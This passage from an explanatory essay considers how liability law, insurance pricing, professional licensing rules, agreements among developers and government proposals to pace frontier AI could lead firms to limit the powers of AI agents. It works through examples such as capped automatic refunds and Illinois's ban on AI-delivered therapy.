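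Liability raises L, the part of the damage that the buyer pays for. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. It lets people claim for injury or damaged property without proving that the maker was at fault. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would do little about a wrong refund.

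Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a monthly bill. Suppose the shop were liable for all of the expected damage, $500 a month. An insurer that added 20% for its own costs would charge $600, more than the $100 that automatic refunds are worth. If a cap on the size of each refund cut the expected damage to $60, the premium would fall to $72, and the shop would buy the agent with the cap. Insurers may therefore encourage agents with limited powers more than models that only answer questions.

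The market for AI insurance is just beginning. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched in 2025 to insure AI agents that pass an audit. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude damage from generative AI. A business whose insurer adopts them bears more of any loss itself, which gives it a reason to choose a narrower output channel. Neither liability nor insurance works well for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the company and its insurer own.

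Licensing rules can require a person to approve certain outputs, however much a customer would pay to skip the check. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions. Licensed therapists may still use it for support, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. A violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

The fine adds to the cost of the wide channel. If a clinic could save $1,000 a month by letting a model treat patients alone, a 10% monthly chance of the maximum fine would cancel the saving. A therapist could also lose a license worth far more than the fine. The state can enforce the rule fairly easily against clinics because it already knows who its therapists are, but enforcement is much harder when someone in distress uses a general chatbot at home.

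**Agreement among developers.** If every developer kept the same limit, buyers could not get a model without it, and no developer would lose customers by keeping it. Companies already cooperate on output channels, but mostly to widen them. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block helped set up a foundation to maintain shared standards for agents, including the Model Context Protocol. An agreement to withhold a popular feature would be harder to reach, and it might break competition law unless a government approved it.

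Bengio would prefer an agreement among governments. He told 80,000 Hours that a coalition of countries could develop advanced AI together, share the benefits and promise not to use it to dominate others, with verification so that members need not trust one another. Such a coalition could pay for a safer kind of AI without its members fearing that they would lose customers to one another, but it would still have to compete with countries and companies outside.

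The best-known proposals of November 2026 would limit how capable models become or how fast they improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments and outside tests. Under his proposal, governments could block dangerous training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards.

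Neither plan restricts what an approved model may send or do. A company could follow both and still sell an agent that reads a customer's email and pays their bills. But slower progress would give LawZero more time to find out whether a system trained with its method can match the models customers already use.
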